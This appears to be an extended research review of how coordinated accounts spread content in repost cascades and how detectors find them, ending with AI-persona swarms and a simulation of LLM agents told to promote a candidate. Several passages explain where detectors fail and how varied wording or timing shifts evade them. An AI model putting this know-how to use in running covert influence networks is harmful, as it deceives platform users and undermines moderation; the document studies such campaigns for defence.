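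*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) compares six recommendation strategies in a simulation. When the recommender drew on the follower graph, posts by creators with many followers entered more users' pools of candidate posts, and those creators gained disproportionate visibility. When posts stayed in circulation for longer, the advantage from early popularity lasted longer. If real feeds behave this way, fifty early likes from controlled accounts could matter more than fifty reposts to their followers, and the likes would not appear in any repost tree.

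### Who can still get the data

Rebuilding a tree with the follower rule requires the follow lists of everyone in it, and X has made these hard to obtain. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports that X's data service no longer supplied follower data. The researchers instead tried to follow all 20,000 participants, so that X's "Followers You Know" page would show them which participants had begun to follow the two accounts in their experiment. But X allowed 400 new follows a day, stopped them at 5,000 and froze several of the accounts they were using. For *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025), researchers sampled accounts to limit the cost of the service and turned to Social Blade, a company that tracks large accounts. They obtained follower data for 2,142 of 4,250 accounts, but this data doesn't show who follows whom.

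Each link missing from a follow list makes a repost between friends look like a repost between strangers. *Revisiting Information Diffusion Beyond Explicit Social Ties* (2025) sorts Twitter reposts by whether a follow link could explain them. Its Turkish data include only cascades with every follow relationship on record.

Anyone can still collect the network on Bluesky. *A Blue Start* (2025) describes a dataset of 36.4 million users and 2.4 billion follow links. But as Failla and colleagues note, the public data don't record when someone sees a post and ignores it. Fitting the independent-cascade model requires these ignored exposures, because the repost probability is reposts divided by chances to repost. A researcher can count followers instead, but many of them never saw the post.

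In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users there, if they need it to study systemic risks such as threats to elections. Requests could in principle cover records of what the recommender showed to whom, and Bekavac and Mayer think they may extend to the recommender's code. Code alone would not be enough, because a published release can be incomplete. In X's release of about 615,000 lines, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings that were left out.

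A few academics have worked inside a platform, as in the Facebook study done with Meta. Platforms have much more data than they publish. Meta can divide Feed views by source, so it evidently logs whether a view came from a friend, a Group or a recommendation. It can also link views and clicks to the reshares that followed, and distinguish users who ignored a post from those who never saw it.

Even WhatsApp cannot trace a message's full path. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) infers the missing steps from the times at which the same message appeared in different sampled groups. Facebook's logs do not show what people saw elsewhere. If someone decided to share a photograph after seeing it in a newspaper, the click record would still point to the Facebook post they shared it from.

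## How coordinated accounts behave inside cascades

Researchers who already know which accounts are coordinated can find those accounts' positions in the rebuilt trees. Cinelli and colleagues did this for Twitter posts about the United Kingdom's December 2019 general election. They rebuilt 49,331 cascades with the follower rule, which links each reposter to the most recent earlier sharer they follow. They labelled 1,192 of the 205,277 accounts that reposted in these cascades as coordinated.

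### Who counted as coordinated

The labelling method comes from Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*. It takes the superspreaders, the 1% of users who reposted most, and scores each pair by how closely the tweets they reposted match. Tweets that few others reposted count for more, because unrelated users are unlikely to repost many of the same obscure tweets by chance. Cinelli and colleagues kept the 1% of pairs with the highest scores and called every account in those pairs coordinated.

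Many of the people this method picks up are campaigners. Nizzoli and colleagues found large clusters of Labour and Conservative supporters, but the tightest coordination was in small groups of activists and political antagonists. One group opposed a tax charge, and another campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose.

The number of coordinated accounts also depends on the cut-off. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) used the median coordination score as the cut-off in the same data and found 5,438 accounts instead of 1,192. When Nizzoli and colleagues tried a strict similarity threshold from earlier work, only six pairs remained.

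### Nearer the author, and sooner

Coordinated accounts differed from the rest on all three measures that Cinelli and colleagues compared:

| Average | Coordinated accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the author | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes before reposting | 259 | 354 |
| Direct descendants (reposts credited to the account) | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The researchers drew 50,000 random resamples from each group and averaged each one. The gaps in position and delay are many times larger than the variation between resamples, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in descendants is 0.08, while the coordinated accounts' resampled averages varied by about 0.12, so it may well be due to chance. That gap was significant in the researchers' test, but the test compared the 50,000 averages on each side, and with that many values even a trivial gap will be significant.

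Position and delay also carry some of the same information. An account that reposts early has few earlier sharers it could be linked to, so the follower rule will usually link it directly to the author. Treating position and delay as independent clues would therefore count some of the evidence twice.

Some of the difference may come from activity rather than coordination. Cinelli and colleagues describe all the accounts they analysed as superspreaders, but Nizzoli and colleagues had only 10,782 superspreaders, so about 95% of the 205,277 reposters must have been ordinary users. People who spend more time on Twitter see posts sooner. A fairer test would compare coordinated superspreaders with other superspreaders. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* made that comparison and found that the coordinated accounts still received more replies, quotes and reposts.

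These averages are weak evidence about any single account. Every repost is at least one step from the author, so the other accounts' average of 1.56 means that at least 44% of their reposts came directly from the author. By Bayes' rule, seeing a direct repost can multiply the odds of coordination by at most $1/0.44$, or about 2.3. The sample had about 171 other accounts for every coordinated one, so after a direct repost the odds against coordination are still at least about 75 to 1.

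Speed has a similar problem. Even the coordinated accounts took more than four hours on average, which is too slow to be called a burst. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) used a much stricter test, looking for accounts that had reposted the same source within ten seconds at least twice. The most obvious group it found systematically reposted popular news sites, including Reuters.

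### Shuffled labels and the 50% mark

Cinelli and colleagues also compared the share of coordinated accounts in each cascade with the cascade's size, number of links and height. They then shuffled the "coordinated" labels at random among the accounts and repeated the comparison. In the real data, high shares of coordinated accounts occurred mostly in small cascades, while the shuffled data had low shares. They concluded that coordinated accounts help a post at the start and that ordinary users drive its later growth.

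The study's design could produce part of this pattern. The similarity score favours accounts that repost obscure tweets, and obscure tweets have small cascades. The sample also included only tweets that at least one coordinated account had reposted, so if a tweet had a single repost, it came from a coordinated account. Shuffling the labels does not preserve this constraint.

The best-known result of the study concerns links between a coordinated and a non-coordinated account. As the share $x$ of coordinated accounts in a cascade rises, the share of these mixed links rises too, then levels off near 50%. The fitted curve is

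$$y = 0.578\,(1 - e^{-3.1x})$$

Cinelli and colleagues infer that adding coordinated accounts beyond about half of a cascade involves no more ordinary users. However, they did not test this curve against shuffled labels. If labels fell at random on a large tree, a link would join one account of each kind with probability $2x(1-x)$, which also reaches 50% when half the accounts are coordinated:

| Share of coordinated accounts | Mixed links, fitted curve | Mixed links, random labels |
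|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 18% |
| 30% | 35% | 42% |
| 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 70% | 51% | 42% |
| 90% | 54% | 18% |

The sampling rule may explain why the two columns diverge only above 50%. Every author in the sample was non-coordinated, so each coordinated account that reposted directly from an author created a mixed link without persuading anyone. The levelling-off is therefore poor evidence of how many ordinary users a campaign can persuade.

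A more direct measure is the share of ordinary users who lose their path to the author when the coordinated accounts are deleted. That share was 82% in a cascade of 911 accounts, 108 of them coordinated, and zero in a cascade of 20 accounts, 16 of them coordinated. It showed no consistent pattern across cascades. The measure also assumes that users who lost their path would never have found the post another way.

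### Accounts that write their own posts

Cinelli and colleagues left out every post whose author was coordinated, so their averages do not apply to an operator who broadcasts original content. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 campaigns that a platform had taken down, and the share of reposts varied widely among them. In one Venezuelan campaign, 578 accounts published 984,980 posts, of which only 1,416 were reposts. In the Ecuadorian campaign, 83% of posts were reposts.

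Dey, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Coordinated Activity Modulates the Behavior and Emotions of Organic Users*, measured how coordinated accounts' own tweets spread. They used similarity to label 1,034 accounts as coordinated in about 3.5 million tweets on the Gaza conflict from September and October 2023. Other users reposted 37% of the coordinated accounts' tweets more than once, and these reposts made up 10.5% of all reposts by users outside the labelled group.

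Only 1,766 of the 1.3 million other users replied to or reposted the coordinated accounts. These users made a tenth of all the reposts, probably more than a hundred each in two months. They may be devoted followers or coordinated accounts that the labelling missed.

The audience varies between campaigns and between the accounts they promote. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) calculated the share of an account's reposts that came from the coordinated group promoting it. Some accounts depended heavily on the group, while others had a broad audience of their own.

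### Reposting the same post again

On X, a user can undo a repost and then repost the same post, which puts it back in followers' feeds. The independent-cascade model gives each account one chance to pass a post on, so it cannot represent this tactic, and a repost tree that lists each account once does not show it. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) searched 4.4 billion reposts in large Japanese-language cascades from April 2025 to March 2026. They found about 895,000 posts that at least one account had reposted three or more times.

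Groups of habitual repeaters converged on only 9.5% of those posts but made 83% of the repeats. Most of this activity promoted what appears to be Chinese-language commercial spam. However, the post with the most repeaters was a convenience-store giveaway that invited people to enter daily, and 18,874 accounts reposted it at least three times.

To see whether repeating worked, Toya and colleagues matched posts that accounts had reposted more than once early on with posts that had grown similarly without repeats. They estimated each repeating account's reach from the number of people who usually reacted after it reposted something once. Posts whose main repeater had low reach grew to a little over 40% of the size of their matches. Posts whose main repeater had high reach ranged from about 30% larger than their matches to about 20% smaller, depending on the length of the early period. Overall,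 repeating made almost no difference compared with a single repost by an account of similar reach. These differences can't be read as causal effects, because accounts with little reach may have been repeating posts that were already failing.

These groups also changed their timing during the year. In April 2025, accounts acting within a minute of each other dominated about 19% of the newly targeted posts. From October the share was below 5%, and the repeats had shifted towards a 24-hour cycle. The same operators may have slowed down, but Toya and colleagues did not follow individual accounts over time.

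### The best possible placement

Di Marco and colleagues compared the influence of coordinated accounts with the most influence they could have had. They defined influence in a tree as the number of non-coordinated accounts that reposted directly from a coordinated one. They then calculated which placement of a given number of coordinated accounts in the same tree would maximise influence.

In a chain where Ben reposts from Ana, Dina from Ben and Farid from Dina, one coordinated account can directly influence at most one ordinary account. Two can influence two, if the coordinated accounts are Ana and Dina. With three, only one ordinary account is left, so the maximum drops to one.

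For large trees, the algorithm works from the ends of the branches towards the author. At each account, it finds the branch's best score for each possible number of coordinated accounts, both if the account is coordinated and if it is not. It then combines these scores at the account above. This gives an exact upper limit for the tree without checking every placement.

In 4,116 of the UK cascades, each with at least 15 accounts, the coordinated accounts came close to the limit only in small cascades and achieved about 10% of it in larger ones. Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, that the accounts' influence was distributed almost as it would be under random placement. The real distribution was 0.097 away from that of random placement and 4.278 away from that of deliberately good placement, where zero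 means identical. This conflicts with the view of Cinelli and colleagues, who used the same cascades, that the accounts' presence seemed to derive from strategic actions.

The 10% figure is probably too harsh, because the best placement may put a coordinated account in the author's position, and Cinelli and colleagues excluded coordinated authors from the data. In a star-shaped cascade of 100 accounts, a coordinated author would influence the 99 others. The real coordinated accounts could only be reposters, so they would influence nobody and score zero, however well their operator had planned.

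### Results by campaign

Di Marco and colleagues also studied accounts that the platform had tied to state-backed operations, using data compiled by Seckin and colleagues. They built 19 networks in which each link runs from an account to one that reposted it. On the 16 networks with at least 500 accounts, they ran the independent-cascade model from the operation's accounts, with a 30% chance of spreading across each link. They compared the spread with that from two other starting sets of the same size, one chosen at random and one taken from the network's core, which they found by repeatedly removing the least connected accounts.

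The operations usually reached many more accounts than random accounts did, and often about as many as the core. Most Iranian campaigns reached more accounts than the core set did, and the Ecuadorian and Cuban campaigns showed a similar pattern. The Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally reached fewer. The number of coordinated accounts did not explain the differences (correlation 0.14), though it ranged from 7 in one Russian network to 2,148 in the network for the United Arab Emirates. The ranking of the three starting sets stayed largely the same for link probabilities from 10% to 90%.

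Several features of the test make these results less impressive than they look:

- The links are reposts that had already happened. An account with many outgoing links is one that many others had reposted, so the simulation partly returns a success that the data had recorded.
- The core is a convenient benchmark, not the best possible starting set. Core accounts tend to share audiences, which wastes some of their reach.
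- The spread includes the starting accounts. In the Emirati network they are 37% of all accounts, so no starting set of that size could do more than 2.7 times as well as another.
- Seckin and colleagues had complete timelines for the operations' accounts but at most 100 posts a day from the comparison accounts, and only on selected dates. The networks therefore record the operations' activity more fully.

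Di Marco and colleagues accordingly call their results estimates of "structural diffusion potential" rather than a reconstruction of what spread.

They also checked whether the contrast with the UK came from the two different methods. From each large network, they took the account that could reach the most others and traced the shortest routes outward from it to form a tree. One of the 16 trees had no coordinated accounts. In most of the other 15, the operation's accounts came close to the best placement, and in the Ecuadorian, Cuban and Emirati trees they did so even with many coordinated accounts. The choice of method therefore does not seem to explain the contrast.

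However, the data also differ in that these trees combine reposts of many posts over several years, and the posts' authors could be coordinated. Di Marco and colleagues suggest that the UK activity may have been ineffective or that the similarity method may have labelled the wrong accounts. The excluded authors are a third possible explanation. None of the 19 networks is Venezuelan, so these data also lack the campaign that posted almost nothing but its own material.

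### Measuring influence and finding accounts

All these studies started with a list of coordinated accounts that had been identified without a diffusion model. Di Marco and colleagues used the operations' accounts as the starting set in an independent-cascade model to calculate the expected number of accounts reached. *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (2018) took a similar approach to links posted by known Russian and Iranian accounts, using the kind of Hawkes model that Zannettou and colleagues later fitted to images. The labels for coordinated accounts came from similar reposting in the UK data and from the platform's investigators in the takedown data.

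Working backwards from the model's scores would not find the coordinated accounts, because the model gives a score to any starting set, including the core accounts that an analyst picked for comparison. Campaigns would need a typical score that other groups lack, but their scores ranged from above the core's to below it, and the UK accounts looked almost randomly placed. Even a set with an unusually high score might just be a few popular accounts, such as newspapers and a singer.

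Estimates of a campaign's influence also depend on how complete the list of its accounts is. Suppose an operator runs fifty accounts and investigators find thirty. If the other twenty repost the thirty, investigators will count those twenty as ordinary users whom the campaign reached, and the campaign will look more influential than it would with the full list.

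## Detectors trained on the timing and shape of spreading

No published detector is known to use the fit of an SIR or independent-cascade model as its test for coordination. Platforms keep the details of their detectors secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that one of them does. The nearest published work fits an epidemic model to the tweets about a story and uses the fitted parameters to predict whether the story is a rumour. Researchers who look for coordination itself have mostly trained machine-learning models on timing and network data.

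### Epidemic models as rumour tests

Jin, Dougherty and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemiological Modeling of News and Rumors on Twitter*, rejected the SIR model because "recovering" has no intuitive meaning on Twitter. They used the SEIZ model, which sorts users into four groups. Susceptible users have not heard the story, exposed users have seen it but not yet tweeted, infected users have tweeted about it, and skeptics have seen it and will not tweet. A susceptible user who meets an infected one tweets at once with probability $p$, and one who meets a skeptic becomes a skeptic with probability $l$. In either case, the user otherwise becomes exposed.

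The researchers fitted the model to eight stories. Four were true, including the Boston Marathon bombing and the pope's resignation, and four were rumours, including one about Fidel Castro's health. For each story they calculated the ratio

$$R_{SI} = \frac{(1-p)\beta + (1-l)b}{\rho + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\beta$ and $b$ are the rates at which susceptible users meet infected users and skeptics. Exposed users tweet at rate $\rho$ after another contact with an infected user and at rate $\varepsilon$ on their own. The ratio compares how fast the exposed group fills with how fast it empties. Three of the true stories had much higher ratios than the rumours, but the fourth, about Michelle Obama's appearance at the Oscars, had a very low one. Jin and colleagues suggest, after seeing this result, that people may have discussed the story like a rumour because she appeared only by video.

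Their fitting errors also provide a small test of whether a poor fit is a useful warning sign. SEIZ fitted the true stories better than the rumours, with an average error of 0.026 against 0.064. But the error also fell almost steadily as the number of tweets rose, from 0.101 for a rumour with 791 tweets to 0.010 for the Boston bombing with about 501,000. SEIZ even fitted the largest rumour, with 11,833 tweets, better than the true Oscars story, with 3,762. A detector that treated a bad fit as suspicious would mostly have flagged small stories.

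A good fit is not very informative either, because the researchers had to estimate six rates and probabilities and the starting size of each group, ten numbers in all, to match one rising curve. They concluded from the fitted values for the Boston bombing that media outside Twitter had done most to set off the tweets. But users in SEIZ become exposed only through other users, so the fitted rates had apparently absorbed the effect of the news coverage.

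Later work gave the ratio little support. According to the survey *Combating Fake News* (2019), nobody had specifically tested the model as a detector of fake news. In *Misinformation Propagation in the Age of Twitter*, the same group (Jin, Wang and colleagues) studied tweets about the 2014 Ebola outbreak and found that rumours can spread just like true news.

Nguyen (2017), in *A Comprehensive Low and High-level Feature Analysis for Early Rumor Detection*, used SEIZ as one of many inputs to a detector. Nguyen followed 360 Twitter events, half of them rumours, for 48 hours. A classifier using only the fitted parameters of epidemic models reached 60% accuracy after 24 hours, when guessing would give 50%. The ratio $R_{SI}$ ranked about thirtieth among some fifty features. The full classifier, which also used wording and information about the users, reached 91% by the end. Epidemic models need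 a lot of data before their parameters settle, and fits to the first ten hours were mostly poor.

An epidemic model that includes an outside source does better when it has more time to observe the spread. Kwon, Cha and Jung (2017), in *Rumor Detection over Varying Time Windows*, studied 60 rumours and 51 other events with a model in which outside shocks hit the population repeatedly. The rumours tended to return in several waves, while most of the other events had a single peak. Over 56 days, the fitted parameters separated rumours from other events with an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the detector catches, on a scale from 0 to 1. The parameters were not available in the first few days, when a platform would most want to act.

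None of this tests for coordination, because a false rumour can spread among people who sincerely believe it, and a coordinated campaign can promote a real product or a true story. *CD-SEIZ* (2020) studied a closer subject, fitting a variant of the model to 1,000 Twitter cascades about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation targeted by coordinated disinformation. But it used the model to predict how the cascades would grow, and left even separating true from false news to future work.

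### Promoted and organic trends

Researchers who looked for campaigns directly began with the shape of the networks. In 2011, Ratkiewicz and colleagues studied astroturf, campaigns that fake grassroots support. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) summarises that line of research as showing that the pattern of who reposts or mentions whom is often a stronger signal than the wording.

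Varol and colleagues needed many campaigns with reliable labels, so they used advertising as a stand-in. Companies paid Twitter to display a hashtag at the top of its list of trends, and Twitter labelled these hashtags as promoted. The researchers collected 75 promoted hashtags from January to April 2013 and 852 organic ones from two weeks in March. For each hashtag, they took the tweets in a 10% sample of Twitter from two days before it trended to two days after.

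They then calculated 487 features for overlapping six-hour windows. The features described the networks of reposts and mentions, the timing of tweets, the users, the wording and the emotional tone. To classify a new hashtag, the program found the five known hashtags whose features had changed most similarly over time. The score was the share of those five that had been promoted. The program could stretch or compress the time axis so that a fast trend could match a slow one.

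The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen promoted hashtag scores higher than a randomly chosen organic one, so guessing gives 50%. The AUC was about 75% when a hashtag began to trend and about 95% afterwards. Early detection is harder partly because only about 15% of a promoted hashtag's tweets came before it began to trend.

Data about the users helped detection most at the start of a trend, perhaps because early adopters reveal something about where it came from. Timing and network features became more important as more people joined, and wording was useful throughout. Promoted and organic hashtags could have very similar curves of tweets per hour, which made them hard to tell apart by eye. Replies made up 7.5% of tweets with promoted hashtags and 20% of tweets with organic ones.

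The classifier's mistakes suggest that it had learned to recognise an outside push, whoever was behind it. It flagged #madmen and #watchsuitstonight as promoted, although Twitter had listed them as organic. Both belonged to television series that had been advertising the hashtags on television and radio, so Varol and colleagues regard these as successes that the labels counted as errors. The classifier also missed some promoted hashtags, such as #sxsw, for a festival. The researchers suspect that some of these had attracted real interest before anyone paid to promote them.

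The 95% is probably optimistic for hidden campaigns, because the advertisers bought their place openly and had no reason to imitate ordinary users. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best features using the same test hashtags on which they reported the result. With 487 features to choose from and only 75 promoted hashtags, some features will look useful by luck.

### Hidden influence between accounts

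A classifier like this one labels hashtags, but a platform has to identify individual accounts to remove a network. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents AMDN-HAGE, a detector that needs only lists of which account acted and when. Each list starts with one post, followed by the reposts and replies it drew. The method assumes that coordinated accounts strongly influence one another's activity and form a small group unlike everyone else.

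A neural network uses the events so far to predict which account will act next and when. Each prediction gives more weight to some earlier events than to others, and the researchers interpret a high weight between two accounts as influence. This is a more flexible version of a Hawkes process, in which each event raises the chance of further events. The network also places every account at a point in an abstract space, where accounts with similar habits are close together. A second part of the model sorts the points into clusters, and an unusually small or tight cluster is the suspected campaign. Training alternates between the two parts until neither improves much.

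Sharma and colleagues tested AMDN-HAGE on 312 accounts of the Internet Research Agency and 1,713 ordinary accounts that had discussed the 2016 US election. The agency is the Russian company behind the images that Zannettou and colleagues traced. Without labels, AMDN-HAGE had a precision of 94% and a recall of 56%, while a standard Hawkes process used in its place had a precision of 39% and a recall of 37%. The influence weights between the Russian accounts were the highest in the data and faded fastest.

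The simpler model caught up once the researchers trained a classifier with labels on what each model had learned about the accounts. The AUC was 0.925 for the Hawkes process and 0.926 for AMDN-HAGE. So fitted models of spreading can carry information about coordination, as long as labeled examples of coordinated accounts are available. Neither result relies on how poorly the model fits the data.

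A high weight doesn't necessarily mean that one account influences another, since posts from accounts with the same operator predict one another anyway. This doesn't hurt detection, because the pattern reveals the network either way. But a common cause such as a football match can produce the same pattern.

The way the two groups were collected may also have helped the model tell them apart. The Russian accounts came from an official list, along with their 1.2 million tweets, while the ordinary accounts came from a search for election keywords. If the records of the Russian accounts are more complete, the model may partly have learned to recognise that difference.

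*VigDet* (Zhang, Sharma and Liu, 2021) adds to the same network the prior assumption that accounts that repeatedly appear under the same posts probably belong together. Used alone, this clue was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 52.5%, partly because coordinated accounts also appear under popular posts with many ordinary users. VigDet therefore either cubes the number of shared posts, to give more weight to pairs that share many, or counts only posts on which both accounts were active over spans that overlap by more than 12 hours. It uses these links to correct the network's grouping, retrains the network on the corrected groups and repeats. On the same 2,025 accounts, the cubed version reached 64% recall at 92% precision, compared with 61% recall for the best version of AMDN-HAGE.

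Both teams also ran their detectors on tweets about COVID-19, where nobody knew which accounts were coordinated. AMDN-HAGE picked out two clusters from about 119,000 accounts. Twitter had suspended about 12% of the accounts in each cluster, compared with 7.5% overall. VigDet flagged 8,000 of 31,000 accounts that had tweeted about vaccines. Of the news links the flagged accounts shared, 55% went to unreliable or conspiracy sites, compared with 23% for the other accounts.

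We would expect these differences if the detectors had found campaigns, but also if they had found people who oppose vaccines and read and repost one another. A quarter of all accounts is a lot for a method that assumes coordinated accounts are rare. Zhang and colleagues insist that VigDet should only help human investigators choose where to look, and that nobody should treat its output as evidence for a decision.

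### Where the 98.7% comes from

Kong and colleagues' Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes model (2023) has the highest score in this literature. It used only the timing of reposts to separate accounts run for Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia from ordinary ones, with a macro-F1 of 98.7% (the average of the F1 scores for four classes, the three countries and the ordinary accounts).

The model represents each account by all the repost cascades in which it took part. Researchers rarely have every repost in a cascade, but Twitter attached a running total to each repost. If one recorded repost is number 10 and the next is number 15, four are missing between them. The model takes both the known times and these missing counts as input. It first trains on unlabelled cascades of tweets that mention YouTube videos. It splits the cascades about each video into two halves and learns to match the halves that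 came from the same video. It then learns the four classes from labelled examples.

The state-backed accounts came from Twitter's releases of accounts it had removed. Ordinary accounts for comparison were harder to find, because when Twitter deletes an operator's post, ordinary users' reposts of it disappear too. Kong and colleagues searched an archived 1% sample of all tweets for reposts of the operators' posts and of posts the operators had reposted. They treated the reposters whom Twitter had not removed as ordinary users, and drew 10,000 of them so that their follower counts had the same distribution as those of the removed accounts.

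This is a better comparison than a random sample of Twitter users, since these people had at least joined the same conversations. But the researchers matched them only on followers, not on how much they posted, and some may be operators that Twitter missed. More importantly, the ordinary accounts' activity came from the 1% sample, while Twitter had released the operators' own tweets in full, so the classifier could have learned some of this difference in how the data were collected. It scored 98.5% even without the missing counts as input, so the counts added little, but the times of the recorded reposts would still be much sparser for one group than for the other.

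Kong and colleagues trained on half of the accounts and tested on the other half, so accounts from the same operation, and even from the same cascades, appeared in both halves. Suppose Russian accounts A and B reposted the same twenty posts on the same days. If A is in the training half and B is in the test half, the training data already contains most of what describes B. The model can then recognise B without having learned how operators behave in general.

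The researchers did not test the model on a campaign that was missing from its training data. Their set-up doesn't allow this, because each country is a separate class and the model can only predict classes it was trained on. A harder test would be to train the model on the Russian and Iranian accounts, then check whether it could tell the Saudi accounts from ordinary users.

This task seems easy compared with the others. A simpler method, which describes accounts with a mixture of fitted Hawkes processes, scored 96.8% on it. The full model reached only 50% when it sorted YouTube videos into four categories, such as music and gaming, from repost timing alone. Repost timing may reveal much more about state-backed accounts than about videos, but the overlap between the two halves could explain some of the gap.

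The groups the model found within the Russian accounts make sense. Accounts in the same group used more similar hashtags than accounts in different groups, although the model had not seen any hashtags. The day after a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014, two of the groups began blaming Ukraine at the same time. One of them later switched to English and spread a hoax about an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana. Kong and colleagues think the groups may correspond to separate troll farms.

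### Old scores and newer data

All of these scores come from accounts that predate the language models now writing posts for AI personas. The tweets behind Varol and colleagues' result date from 2013, the Russian accounts used to test AMDN-HAGE and VigDet were active around the 2016 election, and Kong and colleagues' data end in August 2020. The scores therefore don't show how well the trained detectors would do on posts from 2025 or 2026, which remains an open question.

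Some evidence suggests that timing patterns change quickly. In the Japanese-language cascades that Toya and colleagues studied, near-simultaneous reposting became much rarer between April and October 2025. A classifier trained in spring to look for reposts a few seconds apart would have found far fewer of them by autumn. Kong and colleagues' model would need new labels to adapt, and those would be available only after a platform had caught the new campaigns by other means. AMDN-HAGE needs no labels and does not assume that accounts act at the same moment, so it could be retrained on new data alone.

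Researchers would also have to get the data. Di Marco and colleagues say they worked with retweet networks in 2026 because cascades are hard to obtain. The account-level detectors have an advantage because they need only a list of accounts and times, not a record of who follows whom. Bluesky still makes such lists public.

### From test scores to flagged accounts

Even a detector that worked as well on new campaigns as on old ones would make many mistakes on a real platform, where a much smaller share of accounts is coordinated than in the test data. Coordinated accounts made up about 15% of accounts in the Russian test set and more than two-thirds of those in Kong and colleagues' data.

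Suppose instead that one account in 1,000 is coordinated, and that a detector catches 80% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 accounts, 100 are coordinated and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. The share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 999} \approx 7\%$$

The same calculation works for the two detectors with published precision and recall. In a test set with 312 coordinated and 1,713 ordinary accounts, these two figures determine how many ordinary accounts a detector flagged, and one can then apply that rate to a rarer problem:

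| Detector, without labels | Share of coordinated accounts caught | Share of ordinary accounts flagged | Flags that are right in the test data | Flags that would be right at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDN-HAGE | 56% | 0.6% | 94% | 8% |
| VigDet | 64% | 1.1% | 92% | 6% |

The same detector's precision thus falls from above 90% to below 10%. This assumes that a whole platform's ordinary accounts resemble those in the test. The rate of false flags would be lower if most accounts on the platform are easier to tell from a campaign than people arguing about an election, and it could be higher if the platform has many fan clubs and activist groups.

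Investigators can still use the flags to decide which accounts to check first. In the worked example, a flagged account is 74 times as likely to be coordinated as one picked at random, so checking 1,079 flagged accounts finds 80 coordinated ones, compared with about one among the same number of random accounts.

A second test can reduce false flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 86% of the accounts that both flagged would be coordinated. AMDN-HAGE and VigDet would not meet that condition, because VigDet starts from AMDN-HAGE's network and learns from the same events. A fan club that reposts a new single at noon every Friday could trigger both detectors. Login records or payment details would make a better second test, but only the platform has them.

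## How networks of AI personas spread content

Most of what researchers know about coordinated accounts comes from networks that people ran by hand or with simple scripts. The evidence on AI personas is thinner and more mixed, and includes a forecast, some simulations, studies of a platform built for AI agents, and companies' reports on covert networks they shut down. Simulations can show that a behaviour is possible, but not that real networks behave that way.

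### A forecast of AI swarms

In the version of their paper that *Science* published in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory,
2. coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content,
3. adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and people's responses,
4. operates with minimal human oversight, and
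5. can work across platforms.

They expect varied wording and irregular posting rhythms to defeat detectors that look for suspiciously similar accounts. They also think swarms could work from the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often begins, rather than from its best-connected accounts.

Schroeder and colleagues warn about AI swarms but do not measure any. They describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. The main measurement they cite points to small effects. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content, and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back such human-run operations, but they do not measure how much influence that would add.

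### Ten operators and forty ordinary agents

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small platform where language models ran all 50 accounts. Ten agents were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and a new hashtag. The other forty had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of them leaned towards the candidate. In each of 50 rounds, a recommender showed every agent some posts, and the agent chose whether to post, comment, repost or follow someone.

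The researchers gave the operators no tactics and varied only what they knew. In the first condition, the operators knew their goal but not who shared it. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and a separate agent turned the proposals into a shared strategy. The researchers ran each condition three times.

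| Average | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Overlap in the posts that operators reposted (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Cascade size, counting reposts and comments | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Cascade depth | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

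Even when operators did not know their teammates, 82% of their reposts went to other operators, presumably because operators were the ones writing posts that served the goal. Random reposting would have produced about 18%, since nine of the other 49 accounts were operators. Giving operators a list of their teammates had almost as much effect as holding regular strategy meetings.

Orlando and colleagues measure how "synchronized" the operators' reposting was by comparing which posts two agents reposted, not when they reposted them. Reposting was more synchronized by this measure when the operators knew more, but the simulation is not evidence that AI personas act at the same moment. In the logs, one operator explained a repost by noting that several teammates had already engaged with the post and that another repost might widen its reach. This departs from the independent-cascade model, which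 treats each exposure separately.

Giving the operators a shared strategy rather than a goal alone increased their reach modestly. Ordinary agents reposted the operators' posts 59% more often, but comments per post and audience diversity hardly changed, and the average cascade grew by less than one post. The average cascade depth never exceeded 0.60, so in every condition at least 40% of the operators' posts drew no repost or comment.

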